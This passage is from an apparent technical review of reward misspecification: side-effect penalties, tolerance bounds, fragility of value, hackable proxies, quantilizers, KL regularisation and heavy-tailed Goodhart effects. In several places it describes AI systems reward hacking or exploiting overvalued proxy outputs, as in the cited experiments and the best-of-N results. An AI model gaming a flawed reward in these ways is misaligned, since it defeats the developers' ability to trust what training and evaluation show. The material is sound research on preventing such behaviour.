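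Turner and colleagues tested later correction more directly in their 2022 paper on side effect regularization. They drew 1,000 reward functions at random, and the agent followed AUP for 10 steps before learning which one was its true reward function. AUP beat ordinary learning for 78% of the draws in the crate game, but for only 49% in the game with the person. It also gained a lot under a reward function that penalised the side effect, and lost very little under the negation of that function. No policy can do well under both a reward function and its negation, but a system can remain able to pursue either until it learns which one is right.

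In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reward the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. On its own, this reward gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. In their sushi restaurant game, the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it, because once the dish is eaten, the agent can't complete future tasks that involve it.

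To prevent this, they compare the agent with a reference agent that has done nothing since the start. If the agent is n steps from a goal and the reference agent is m steps from it, the agent gets credit for the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ. Saving the dish then earns no extra reward. They prove that, in worlds without randomness, doing nothing is optimal under this reward for an agent with no other task.

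In the four games small enough for exact calculations, the method avoided both interference and side effects. Rewarding the agent only for being able to return to its starting state failed in games where the task required an irreversible step, because after that step the agent had already lost the reward and further side effects could not reduce it. A neural-network version that could handle larger games was less reliable. In a puzzle with three boxes, it caused about one side effect per game, compared with three for an ordinary agent.

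Both methods need a default course of action to compare against, and no default works in every case. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. If each action is compared with doing nothing at that step, the agent has no reason to close the door, because once the door is open, the vase will break by default. Comparing with never having acted solves this problem, but that comparison also led the AUP agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

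Recent work has adapted these ideas to language models and to formal safety guarantees. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a version of AUP as one of five ranked objectives, below deference to humans and above the task itself. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary reward functions with scores from overseer models and adjusts the penalty's weight as the system runs. In one text game, this method cut the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with little or no loss of reward.

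Other recent experiments measure the harm caused by irreversibility. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to move objects on a table without anyone resetting the scene. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. When they added a shelf within the arm's reach to catch falling objects, no runs ended that way, although objects left the table just as often.

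In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) changed users' instructions while a language-model agent was working on tasks such as planning an event. Each change contradicted an action the agent had already taken and could not undo, only compensate for, such as sending an email. Another model rated the results from 1 to 5.

| How the agent handled the change | Average rating | Completed steps discarded |
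|---|---|---|
| Knew the final instructions from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Started again | 3.17 | 11.4 |
| Went back to just before the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.8 |
| Ignored the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back only as far as necessary worked about as well as starting again and wasted far less work, but neither did as well as knowing the instructions from the start. An agent can reduce this loss by checking before it acts. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes a standard way for software tools to declare whether an action is reversible. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) calculates the cost of undoing an action, so an agent can ask a human first if it is too high.

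### Averaging before or after scoring

When a policy affects several people and involves chance, one can score the outcome of each run and then average the scores, or average each person's outcomes over runs and then score the averages. These two methods can favour different policies, and Kim and colleagues treat both.

Suppose two people want the same ticket, worth 1 to whoever gets it, and the score is the value the worse-off person receives. A system can flip a coin for the ticket or give each person something worth 0.3.

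| Plan | Average first, then score | Score each run, then average |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin for the ticket | 0.5 | 0 |
| Give each person something worth 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each person can expect 0.5 from the coin flip, but in every run one of them gets nothing. If the score is the total, scoring the average outcome gives the same result as scoring each run and averaging the scores. For any concave score, scoring the average outcome gives a result at least as high.

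To find the guaranteed fraction, one takes the expected value under each specification and then finds the lowest fraction. Lotteries can raise it because the averaging comes first. If one instead finds the lowest fraction in each run and then averages these, a lottery's score is the average of its options' scores, so it cannot beat the best single option. In the short-story example, the best lottery between the blunt critique and the polite remarks guarantees 0.69 when one averages first, but only 0.38 when one scores each run, which is less than the 0.5 from always giving the critique. With K options that have nothing in common, scoring each run lowers a lottery's guarantee from 1/K to 0. A compromise option that achieves 0.8 under every specification scores 0.8 either way.

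Averaging first makes sense if the values are unknown and the developer cares about expected value. But when people disagree about the values, the person who gets nothing may not accept a fair chance as compensation. Kim and colleagues favour scoring each run when the result of a single run matters most, and averaging first when the policy runs many times and the rewards add up. If the system flips a coin for each of 100 tickets, the person who gets fewer still gets about 46 on average. The split is this even only because the system makes a new draw for each ticket. If a developer instead trains two models and picks one at random to release, there is only one draw, and the losing side loses every time.

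The choice also affects how hard it is to find the best policy. If we average first, the score depends only on the occupancy measure, so a linear program can still maximise the worse-off person's expected value. If we score each run, the score depends on which rewards occur together in the same run, and the state has to include what each person has received so far.

A system that acts for long enough can often cycle through its options instead of choosing at random. If it gives the 100 tickets to the two people alternately, each gets exactly 50, and averaging before scoring gives the same result as scoring before averaging. A robot that keeps walking through the ten rooms in a fixed order gets at least 0.096 of the best value in every run, while one that stays in a random room gets 0.1 on average but nothing in nine runs out of ten. The system can't cycle through the leaves of the tree, because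 it can reach only one.

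## When does the best policy for the stated values stay good for the true ones?

The best policy for the stated values is nearly best for the true values if the two specifications give every policy nearly the same value. This condition is hard to check because it covers policies that nobody has tried. A developer can usually show only that the two specifications agree on average or in most cases. Even with that much agreement, the best policy for the stated values can be the worst possible one for the true values.

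### The tolerance bound

Let w be the stated specification and v the true one, and suppose that w(π) and v(π) differ by at most ε for every policy π. The system follows b, the best policy under w. Let a be the best policy under v. Then

v(b) ≥ w(b) − ε ≥ w(a) − ε ≥ v(a) − 2ε.

The first and last steps hold because the two specifications are close, and the middle step holds because no policy beats b under w. So b's regret under the true specification is at most 2ε.

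The loss can reach 2ε. If two policies are truly worth 1 and 0.8, but the stated specification assigns both a value of 0.9, then ε is 0.1 and the system may pick the second policy and lose 0.2.

The bound also covers infinite specification sets. If every candidate is within ε of the stated specification, policy b has regret of at most 2ε under all of them. Adding a constant to w or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so a developer may shift and rescale w to bring it as close to v as possible.

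A similar bound holds for ratios. Suppose all values are positive and the ratio w(π)/v(π) differs by at most a factor of W between any two policies. Then b obtains at least 1/W of the best value under v. If w overvalues every policy by the same factor, b is still optimal under v.

Small errors in the reward add up for a policy that acts over time. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an error of 0.01 in each step's reward can change a policy's value by 1, so the regret can reach 2. That is minor if the best policy's total reward is 100, but if rewards are rare and its total is only 2, the bound doesn't rule out a policy that gets no reward at all.

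Overestimates do more damage than underestimates. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a more detailed bound, which implies that

regret of b ≤ [v(a) − w(a)] + max over π of [w(π) − v(π)].

The first term is how much w undervalues the truly best policy, and the second is the most it overvalues any policy. The stated specification can undervalue any number of mediocre policies by any amount without harm, but giving a single bad policy a high enough score will make the system choose it.

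These bounds concern the policy that is best under w, which training may never reach. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a milder error that can still slow training. If a model already gives a bad reply often, and the proxy scores that reply above the model's current average but below the best reply, training can stall near the bad reply.

### Why a small average error is not enough

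Developers usually report a learned reward function's average error on a sample of data. Suppose a reward model scores every reply correctly except one, which is worth 0 but gets a score of 2. The best reply is worth 1. If the bad reply makes up one in 40,000 replies in the data, the mean squared error is only 0.0001, but a policy that maximises the learned reward gives the bad reply every time.

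A low average error guarantees less about a policy's value when the policy's choices differ more from the data. If the policy chooses each reply at most C times as often as it appears in the data, and the mean squared error is m, then the error in the policy's value is at most √(C × m). With m = 0.0001 and C = 4, this limit is 0.02. For the policy that always gives the bad reply, C is 40,000 and the limit is 2, which equals its actual error. Spreading choices over many good options can keep C small, which is one reason to do so instead of taking the single best.

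Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this kind of argument in *Pointwise or Pairwise* to bound regret in terms of prediction error. They first remove any error that is the same for all replies to a prompt. For example, if raters mark down every reply to a difficult question by the same amount, the order of the replies does not change. In one case they describe, such errors make learning directly from the ratings fail, while learning from differences between ratings gives a regret that shrinks as the data grow. However, in their analysis of linear reward models, neither method is always better.

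Choosing the option with the highest estimate also favors options whose value is overestimated. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another is worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The worse option has the higher estimate about 8% of the time. If 1,000 options are worth 0 instead of just one, one of them has the highest estimate about 88% of the time, even though each estimate is as accurate as before.

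This effect is known as the optimizer's curse. Buckman and colleagues argue that it is likely to be severe in practice because most tasks have far more bad policies than good ones and far too little data to evaluate them all. Their guarantee for a system that simply picks the policy with the highest estimated value is strong only if the data are informative about every policy. They propose that systems instead prefer policies whose value is less uncertain.

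More data of the same kind may not help. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier that learned to associate insects with leaves, so it can fail when an insect appears against another background. If every insect in the data is on a leaf, the data can't reveal the mistake.

### Proxies that are almost right and lead to the worst outcome

Some researchers call human values fragile, meaning that strongly optimising a slightly wrong version of them could produce an outcome with no value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies when this can happen. In its model, developers check that an AI system's value function is close to the human one and then let the system optimise the world.

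The optimiser starts from a probability distribution over states of the world and shifts probability towards states that score highly on the system's value function, g. Its power, k, measures how strongly it does this. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and nearly all the probability moves to states where g is close to its maximum. For example, an optimiser can multiply the starting probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and then rescale the results to add up to 1.

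A value function is catastrophic if every optimiser that pursues it with ever more power drives expected human value down to its lowest value in any state. A partial version requires only that human value end up at or below some chosen level.

In the simplest version, human values and the proxy each assign a score between 0 and 1 to every one of a finite number of states. The developers can guarantee only that the two differ on at most a share β of the states. If humans do not value all states equally and give no state a score of 1, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. Copying the human values and changing the worst state's score to 1 produces such a proxy. If β is lower, the proxy cannot differ from human values on even one state.

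Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction, where a system sets two switches for two trains.

| Switches | Human value | System's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The system is right about three of the four states, so it passes any check that allows 25% disagreement. If all four states are equally likely at first, the optimiser described above has these effects:

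| Power k | Probability of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With 20 switches there are over a million states, so the developers would have to guarantee that disagreement occurs in less than one state in a million.

The condition is easier to meet if humans consider some states perfect. Provided that humans assign at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy then exists exactly when

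β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) / (number of states).

For example, if 9 out of 100 states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must misscore at least 10. It has to raise the score of a worst state and lower the score of every perfect one. No score can exceed 1, so any perfect state that kept its score would be among the best under the proxy, and some optimisers would end up there. Without that ceiling, the proxy could score a worst state at 2, and one mistake would be enough again. A proxy that only raises a worst state to 1 is not catastrophic by the definition, but a system that breaks the tie in that state's favour still ends up there.

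These theorems are consistent with the tolerance bound. The developers in the model limit how many scores are wrong, but not how wrong each one can be. At the junction, one score is wrong by 1. Even after the most favourable shift, ε is 0.5, so the bound allows a regret of up to 1, which is more than the largest possible loss of 0.9.

Cross and colleagues also consider a continuous world, where each state is a point in an n-dimensional box. Human and system values are continuous functions that both range from 0 to 1. The developers sample states from a probability density and guarantee that the two functions differ by more than α with probability below β. A catastrophic proxy exists however small α and β are. They construct one by adding a narrow spike that reaches 1 at a state humans value at 0, with a few adjustments elsewhere. A narrow enough spike almost never shows up in the sample.

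A limit on how steeply values can change would rule out very narrow spikes. Suppose neither function can change by more than 10 per unit of distance, and α is 0.1. In one dimension, a catastrophic proxy must then differ from human values by more than α on at least 4.5% of the line, so a uniform sample can detect it. But in ten dimensions, this share can fall to about 3 in 100 trillion if distance means the largest difference in any coordinate.

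### How likely such proxies are

The fragility theorems prove that a bad proxy can pass the check, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues say their spike is not particularly natural, and that the most natural proxies that pass a strict check should be well aligned. Calculating the risk would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training might produce. Machine learning tends to favour simple functions, but how probable this makes any one function depends heavily on how one defines simplicity.

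Experiments with random rewards provide some evidence. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, drew pairs of reward functions at random in small environments such as grids and trees. They used one of each pair as the true reward and blended it with the other in different proportions to make proxies. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. This figure counts drops of any size, and a random blend may differ a lot from a reward function designed by people or learned from data.

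They explain the pattern using the polytope of achievable visit counts. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest also raises the true reward at first. When the policy reaches the edge of the polytope, it has to move along the edge, which may lower the true reward, though this is less likely when the angle is small.

A standard training method can also produce a severely wrong proxy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream for health reasons. A system that assumes people choose what they enjoy will conclude that this person likes vegetables.

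In one formal example, a system has to pass through an unpleasant intermediate state, worth −1 per step, to reach a goal worth 20. It then returns to a neutral state that takes 15 steps on average to leave. The best policy repeats this cycle and earns about 1.1 per step. People who compare single steps prefer the one that leads to the intermediate state, because it brings the system closer to the goal. Standard reward learning treats that preference as a sign that the state itself is good. Even with unlimited comparisons that connect all the states, the policy that maximises the learned reward stays in the intermediate state forever and earns −1 per step, the lowest average possible. The error comes from a wrong assumption about how people choose.

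In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues give a more general reason to expect bad proxies. They assume that the true values of different outcomes are independent of one another and of what the system can bring about. A proxy whose optimum is safe must then contain a lot of information about the true values, because it has to identify safe outcomes for every situation the system might face. In a simple case, 1% of outcomes are safe and the system can bring about a random one in a million of all outcomes. For the proxy's optimum to be safe at least half the time, the proxy must contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about which outcomes are safe.

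That is less than 300 kilobytes, which is small for a modern dataset. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because fully describing even one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy may need to cover millions or billions of them. But this depends heavily on the independence assumption, under which knowing that one outcome is good gives no information about similar outcomes. They relax this assumption by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the requirement could still be prohibitive. The theorem also applies only to a system that fully optimises its proxy.

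### When the stated values leave something out

Some things people care about are hard to measure, so a developer may know that a specification is incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, all of which people want more of. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes, and the proxy specification includes only some of them.

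They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level there. Otherwise the system could lower a missing attribute a little further to raise one that the proxy includes.

In their example, a recommender system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only the first two. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0, and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

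| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy's optimum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy raises true utility at first and even passes through the best possible state. The proxy's optimum is worse than the starting state but still achieves 71% of the maximum true utility, because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0.

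Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for any level of utility, continuing to change the world in any one direction must eventually exhaust the available resources or push utility below that level. Under some technical conditions, this holds if, for example, extra amounts of each attribute add less and less utility relative to the resources they use. Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. Optimising any proxy that omits this attribute then eventually pushes true utility below any given level.

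For example, suppose two attributes x and y sum to at most 10, true utility is 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y), and the proxy counts only x. The best possible true utility is about 1.99.

| Lowest possible y | True utility at the proxy's optimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| −3 | −18 |
| −10 | −22,024 |

The limit on y therefore determines whether the same mistake loses half of the available utility or thousands of times as much. If the system can't change the missing attributes at all, the problem disappears, because a proxy that scores the other attributes correctly rises exactly when true utility does.

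The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this model covers only proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy may instead include every attribute but combine them too simply, for example by adding them up without the right weights. It may also measure something people don't care about that is usually correlated with something they do care about.

Neth also objects that the first condition doesn't imply that optimising the proxy makes things worse than they are now, and that it excludes any utility function with a lowest value, although proxies can fail under those too. He suggests asking whether some attribute missing from the proxy matters so much that every state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. If so, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing.

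In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y can be any non-negative amounts with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and true utility is x + y. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about (4.25, 0), which has a true utility of 4.25. This is a loss if the world starts at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a small gain if it starts at (2, 2), where utility is 4. The highest possible utility is about 6.64, so the proxy's optimum achieves 64% of the maximum from either start.

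Cross and colleagues take up Neth's point about proxies that count every attribute but trade them off differently from humans. If the attributes are bounded, the optimum of such a proxy lies on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that some proxy of this kind reduces human value to a given level or below if and only if some point on the frontier has human value that low. In the recommender example, the worst point on the frontier has a revenue of 10 and nothing else, for a true utility of 10. A proxy that counts all four attributes therefore guarantees at least half of the best value, however it trades them off.

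Knowing the weights roughly can give a better guarantee, for example when people disagree about how much weight to give different people's utilities. If true utility is a weighted sum of non-negative attributes and each weight is between 1 and 1.5, maximising the unweighted sum achieves at least two thirds of the highest possible true utility. A proxy that omits an attribute has no such guarantee, because it gives that attribute a weight of 0.

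### Why almost all pairs of rewards are hackable

When all randomised policies are available, almost every pair of reward functions is hackable in the earlier sense, so some change of policy raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. This is because a policy's value is a linear function of its visit counts, so each reward function defines a direction in which value rises fastest. If the two directions differ, there is a third direction that raises value under one reward function and lowers it under the other. A policy that takes every action with positive probability can be changed slightly in any direction, including that one.

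Skalse and colleagues show that ignoring bad policies doesn't help, because visit counts can still vary in every direction among policies arbitrarily close to optimal under the proxy. The result changes if only a finite number of policies are available, such as all the deterministic ones. As long as those policies do not all have the same visit counts, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently without giving them all the same value. For example, suppose a robot can clean or not clean each of three rooms, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards cleaning only two of them, the attic and the bedroom, is unhackable.

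As in the cleaning-robot example, a hackable pair of specifications can share a best policy, and the two may barely differ. Suppose one specification gives three options values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and another gives them 1, 0.49 and 0. A lottery that picks the first option with probability 0.495 and the third otherwise is worth 0.495 under both. The middle option is worth more than the lottery under the first specification but less under the second, so the pair is hackable. The first option is still best under both, so its guaranteed fraction is 1. Hackability requires only that the specifications rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and those policies may be far from the best or almost equal in value to each other.

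An unhackable proxy can also have a bad optimum. Suppose three deterministic policies have true values of 0, 0.01 and 1, and proxy values of 0, 1 and 1. No switch between these policies raises the proxy value while lowering the true value, but a system that maximises the proxy may choose the policy with a true value of 0.01.

A policy that is best under both rewards also helps only if the system finds it. The earlier proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, so cleaning the attic alone scores as well as cleaning all three rooms. But if each room is worth the same, cleaning the attic alone gets only a third of the true reward. A developer who knew the true reward could choose between the two policies, but then they wouldn't need the proxy.

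Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend checking any policy trained on them before deployment. But they say their definition is arguably too strict, and note that a hackable proxy may never cause harm. They cite tests by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a definition closer to what a developer wants to know. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under an existing reference policy is hackable if its optimum has a lower true value than that policy. In the three-option example, neither specification is hackable with respect to the other in this sense, because both have the same optimum. A robot that cleans only the attic would count as hacking if it replaced one that usually cleaned two or three rooms. *Repairing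 Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and proves, under its assumptions, that its corrected proxies are not hackable. The proof guarantees only that the new policy is no worse than the reference policy, which may itself be far from the best.

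## Which policies tolerate more error than the optimum of the stated values?

A policy that spreads its choices over many options that score well on the stated values can tolerate errors in those values that would make the optimum a bad choice. This works when there are many good options and few errors, or when the policy stays close to behaviour people already trust. Each method protects against particular errors, and most give up some performance on the stated values.

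### Choosing at random among many good options

Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and 1,000 options score at least 0.95 on the proxy. The true scores differ from the proxy's on at most 10 options, but nobody knows which. The proxy's top option may be one of the 10, and may be worth 0. If the system instead picks one of the 1,000 at random, at least 990 of them really are worth 0.95 or more, so its expected true value is at least

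0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405.

No option is worth more than 1, so this policy guarantees about 94% of the best achievable value, whichever 10 options the proxy gets wrong. The fragile proxies of the previous section lead to disaster because the optimiser puts nearly all its probability on one option that the proxy gets wrong.

If M options score at least s and at most B scores are wrong, choosing uniformly at random among the M guarantees an expected value of at least s × (1 − B/M). No policy can guarantee more when the M options score exactly s and all others score 0. No matter how a policy divides its probability among the M options, the B it is most likely to choose receive at least B/M of that probability, and those B may be the worthless ones.

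So the bound is high only when there are many good options and few errors. With only 20 good options and the same 10 errors, it falls to 0.475, and with 10 good options it falls to 0. When errors are more common, accepting slightly worse options can raise the bound. Suppose another 9,000 options score 0.90. With 10 errors, choosing among the best 1,000 guarantees 0.94 and choosing among all 10,000 guarantees 0.90. With 200 errors, the guarantee is 0.76 for the best 1,000 and 0.88 for all 10,000.

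These figures are averages over the draw. One draw in a hundred may still produce a worthless option, and a system that makes 100 fresh draws may have a 63% chance of hitting at least one. The bound also assumes that the worst possible score is 0. If each of the 10 options were worth −1,000, the expected value would be about −9.

The number of errors also depends on what counts as a separate option. If each distinct text is an option, one bad reply may come in 500 wordings, so a single flaw in the proxy counts as 500 errors. It is often better to measure the total probability of the errors under a distribution that people trust.

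### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers use such a distribution. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if that crashes the market.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over options, such as what human professionals do in the same situation. It ranks the options by their proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples from the remaining options in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.01, it samples from the highest-scoring 1% of human attempts. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it picks the highest-scoring option that people might ever choose.

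Let D(a) be the probability of option a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding part of the distribution and rescaling the rest multiplies each probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. For any cost function c that is never negative,

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) · c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the trusted cost. This bound holds for every non-negative cost function at once, so the designer doesn't need to know what the costs are. If professionals crash the market once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 crashes it at most once in 10,000 attempts.

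No policy with the same guarantee scores higher on the proxy than a quantilizer. For each option a, one possible cost function is 1 for a and 0 for everything else, so any policy with this guarantee must choose a with probability at most D(a)/q. Within those limits, a policy gets the highest proxy score by giving the top-ranked options their maximum probability first, as a quantilizer does.

This result also applies to wrong values if we define an option's cost as the amount by which the proxy overvalues it. If this cost averages δ under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's true value is at least its proxy value minus δ/q. Suppose the 1,000 good options from before are the top 1% of 100,000 equally trusted options, so q = 0.01. If the proxy overvalues only ten of the 100,000, each by at most 1, then δ is at most 0.0001, and the quantilizer loses at most 0.01 from a proxy value of at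 least 0.95.

How much performance it gives up depends on how often people do well. The table compares two jobs and assumes that people cause a disaster once in a million attempts. In the first job, their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, nearly every attempt scores 0.5 and one in a million scores 1.

| q | Highest possible chance of disaster | Average score, even spread | Average score, rare best option |
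|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 1.00 | 0.505 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A quantilizer does almost as well as the optimum on the stated values when good attempts are common. But if the best option is something people almost never do, a quantilizer that finds it reliably has no useful guarantee against errors in those values.

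The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If people do some kind of harm in 1% of attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do it every time. Random computer programs would be a poor choice, because a harmful program 20 bits long turns up about once in a million draws. The limit weakens quickly if the system applies it separately at each step. Picking from the top tenth of actions at each of 20 steps can make a harmful plan 10²⁰ times as likely as it would be if people were acting, while ranking whole plans once keeps the factor at 10.

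Developers of language models often use a similar method called best-of-N, in which the model writes N replies and a reward model picks one. A reply has to be among the N to win, so it comes up at most N times as often as it would without selection. This is the quantilizer's limit with 1/q = N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose at first as N grew and then fell, because the reward model increasingly picked replies that it overvalued.

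They also prove a lower bound on the worst-case regret of any method that relies on the same base model and flawed reward model. Let m be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's replies. Let C be the average, over the best policy's replies, of how many times more likely each reply is under that policy than under the base model. The worst-case regret is at least √(C × m)/4, which is 0.025 when C = 100 and m = 0.0001. Their own method penalises policies with a high C, and its performance does not decline as N grows.

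### Regularisation as protection against an adversary

A more common way to keep a language model close to a trusted one is to penalise its KL divergence from a reference policy π₀, usually the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the options that the new policy π chooses. Training then maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence,

where a small β means a strong penalty. Many reinforcement learning methods instead add an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its choices evenly. This leads to the same policy as a KL penalty with a uniform reference.

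Adding such a penalty is equivalent to preparing for an imaginary adversary who can change the reward function. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves this for the entropy bonus. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extends the result to any convex penalty and shows that the resulting policy is optimal for the worst reward function the adversary can choose.

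The exact set of changes for a KL penalty comes from Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of option a, with a negative number for an increase. The adversary may make any change for which

Σ π₀(a) · exp(β · Δ(a)) ≤ 1.

The penalised objective equals the policy's average reward after the worst of these changes. To see why, use the fact that an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average:

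Σ π(a) · log[π₀(a) · exp(β · Δ(a)) / π(a)] ≤ log Σ π₀(a) · exp(β · Δ(a)) ≤ 0.

The left side is β times the policy's average loss, minus its KL divergence. So the average loss is at most the penalty, which is the KL divergence divided by β. The adversary can cause this maximum loss by setting Δ(a) = (1/β) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)), which lowers the rewards of options that the policy chooses more often than the reference does.

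Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the set with two actions worth 1.1 and 0.8. With β = 1 and a reference policy that picks each half the time, the results are:

| Policy | Average stated reward | Worst case within the set |
|---|---|---|
| First action always | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| First action with probability 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Each action with probability 1/2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The policy in the middle row maximises the penalised objective. It gives up 0.13 of the stated reward and more than doubles the worst-case reward. After the adversary's worst change, both actions are worth 0.96, so switching between them gains nothing.

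The set allows larger errors on rarer options, but the limit grows slowly. The adversary can lower an option's reward by at most log(1/π₀(a))/β. With β = 1, the limit is 0.7 for an option the reference policy chooses half the time, and 13.8 for one it chooses once in a million times.

The set also has an awkward feature. When the adversary changes nothing, the sum already equals 1, so any decrease has to come with an increase elsewhere. A proxy that overvalues one reply and scores every other reply correctly is therefore just outside the set. The same proof still covers it if we add a term to the bound. For any error Δ,

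average loss ≤ (1/β) × KL divergence + (1/β) × log Σ π₀(a) · exp(β · Δ(a)).

The previous section described a worthless reply that makes up 1/40,000 of the data and gets a score of 2. The extra term for this error grows as the penalty weakens, from 0.0002 at β = 1 to 0.09 at β = 5 and 0.94 at β = 10, so an error that is almost harmless under a strong penalty can cause a large loss under a weak one.

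Eysenbach and Levine tested the theorem on four simulated control tasks. Policies trained with and without an entropy bonus both earned high stated rewards, but only those trained with the bonus still earned high rewards after the worst change in the set the theorem defines. The experiment doesn't show that developers' actual mistakes fall within that set.

### Errors with heavy tails

The extra term in the bound is finite only if very large errors are rare enough. If the distribution of errors is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, the term is infinite for every β, so no penalty, however strong, gives a guarantee.

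*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. They do this by making extremely overvalued replies slightly more common.

For example, suppose that a reply's error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. Under the reference policy, one reply in a trillion then has an error above a million. A new policy can give such replies once in 100,000 times and otherwise behave like the reference policy. This raises the average proxy reward by about 20, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only about 0.00015. The true value hardly changes because such replies are still rare.

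The outcome can be much better if errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that gradually weakening the penalty then raises true value without limit, provided that true value is also light-tailed, is independent of the error, and has no upper limit. They say the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

Quantilizers also have trouble with heavy tails when q is very small. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among options whose proxy score is above a threshold. They assume that errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the system's choices returns to that of the trusted distribution, because very high scores are almost always due to large errors.

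For a fixed q, however, a quantilizer still has a guarantee that a KL penalty lacks. Here Δ is the amount by which the proxy overvalues an option, and all averages are over the reference policy's choices:

| Limit on the policy | Largest possible average loss | What the bound needs |
|---|---|---|
| Each option at most 1/q times as likely as under the reference | average of Δ, divided by q | A finite average error |
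| Average likelihood ratio at most C | √(C × average of Δ²) | A finite average squared error |
| KL divergence at most k | (k + log of the average of exp(βΔ))/β, for any β above 0 | Light tails |

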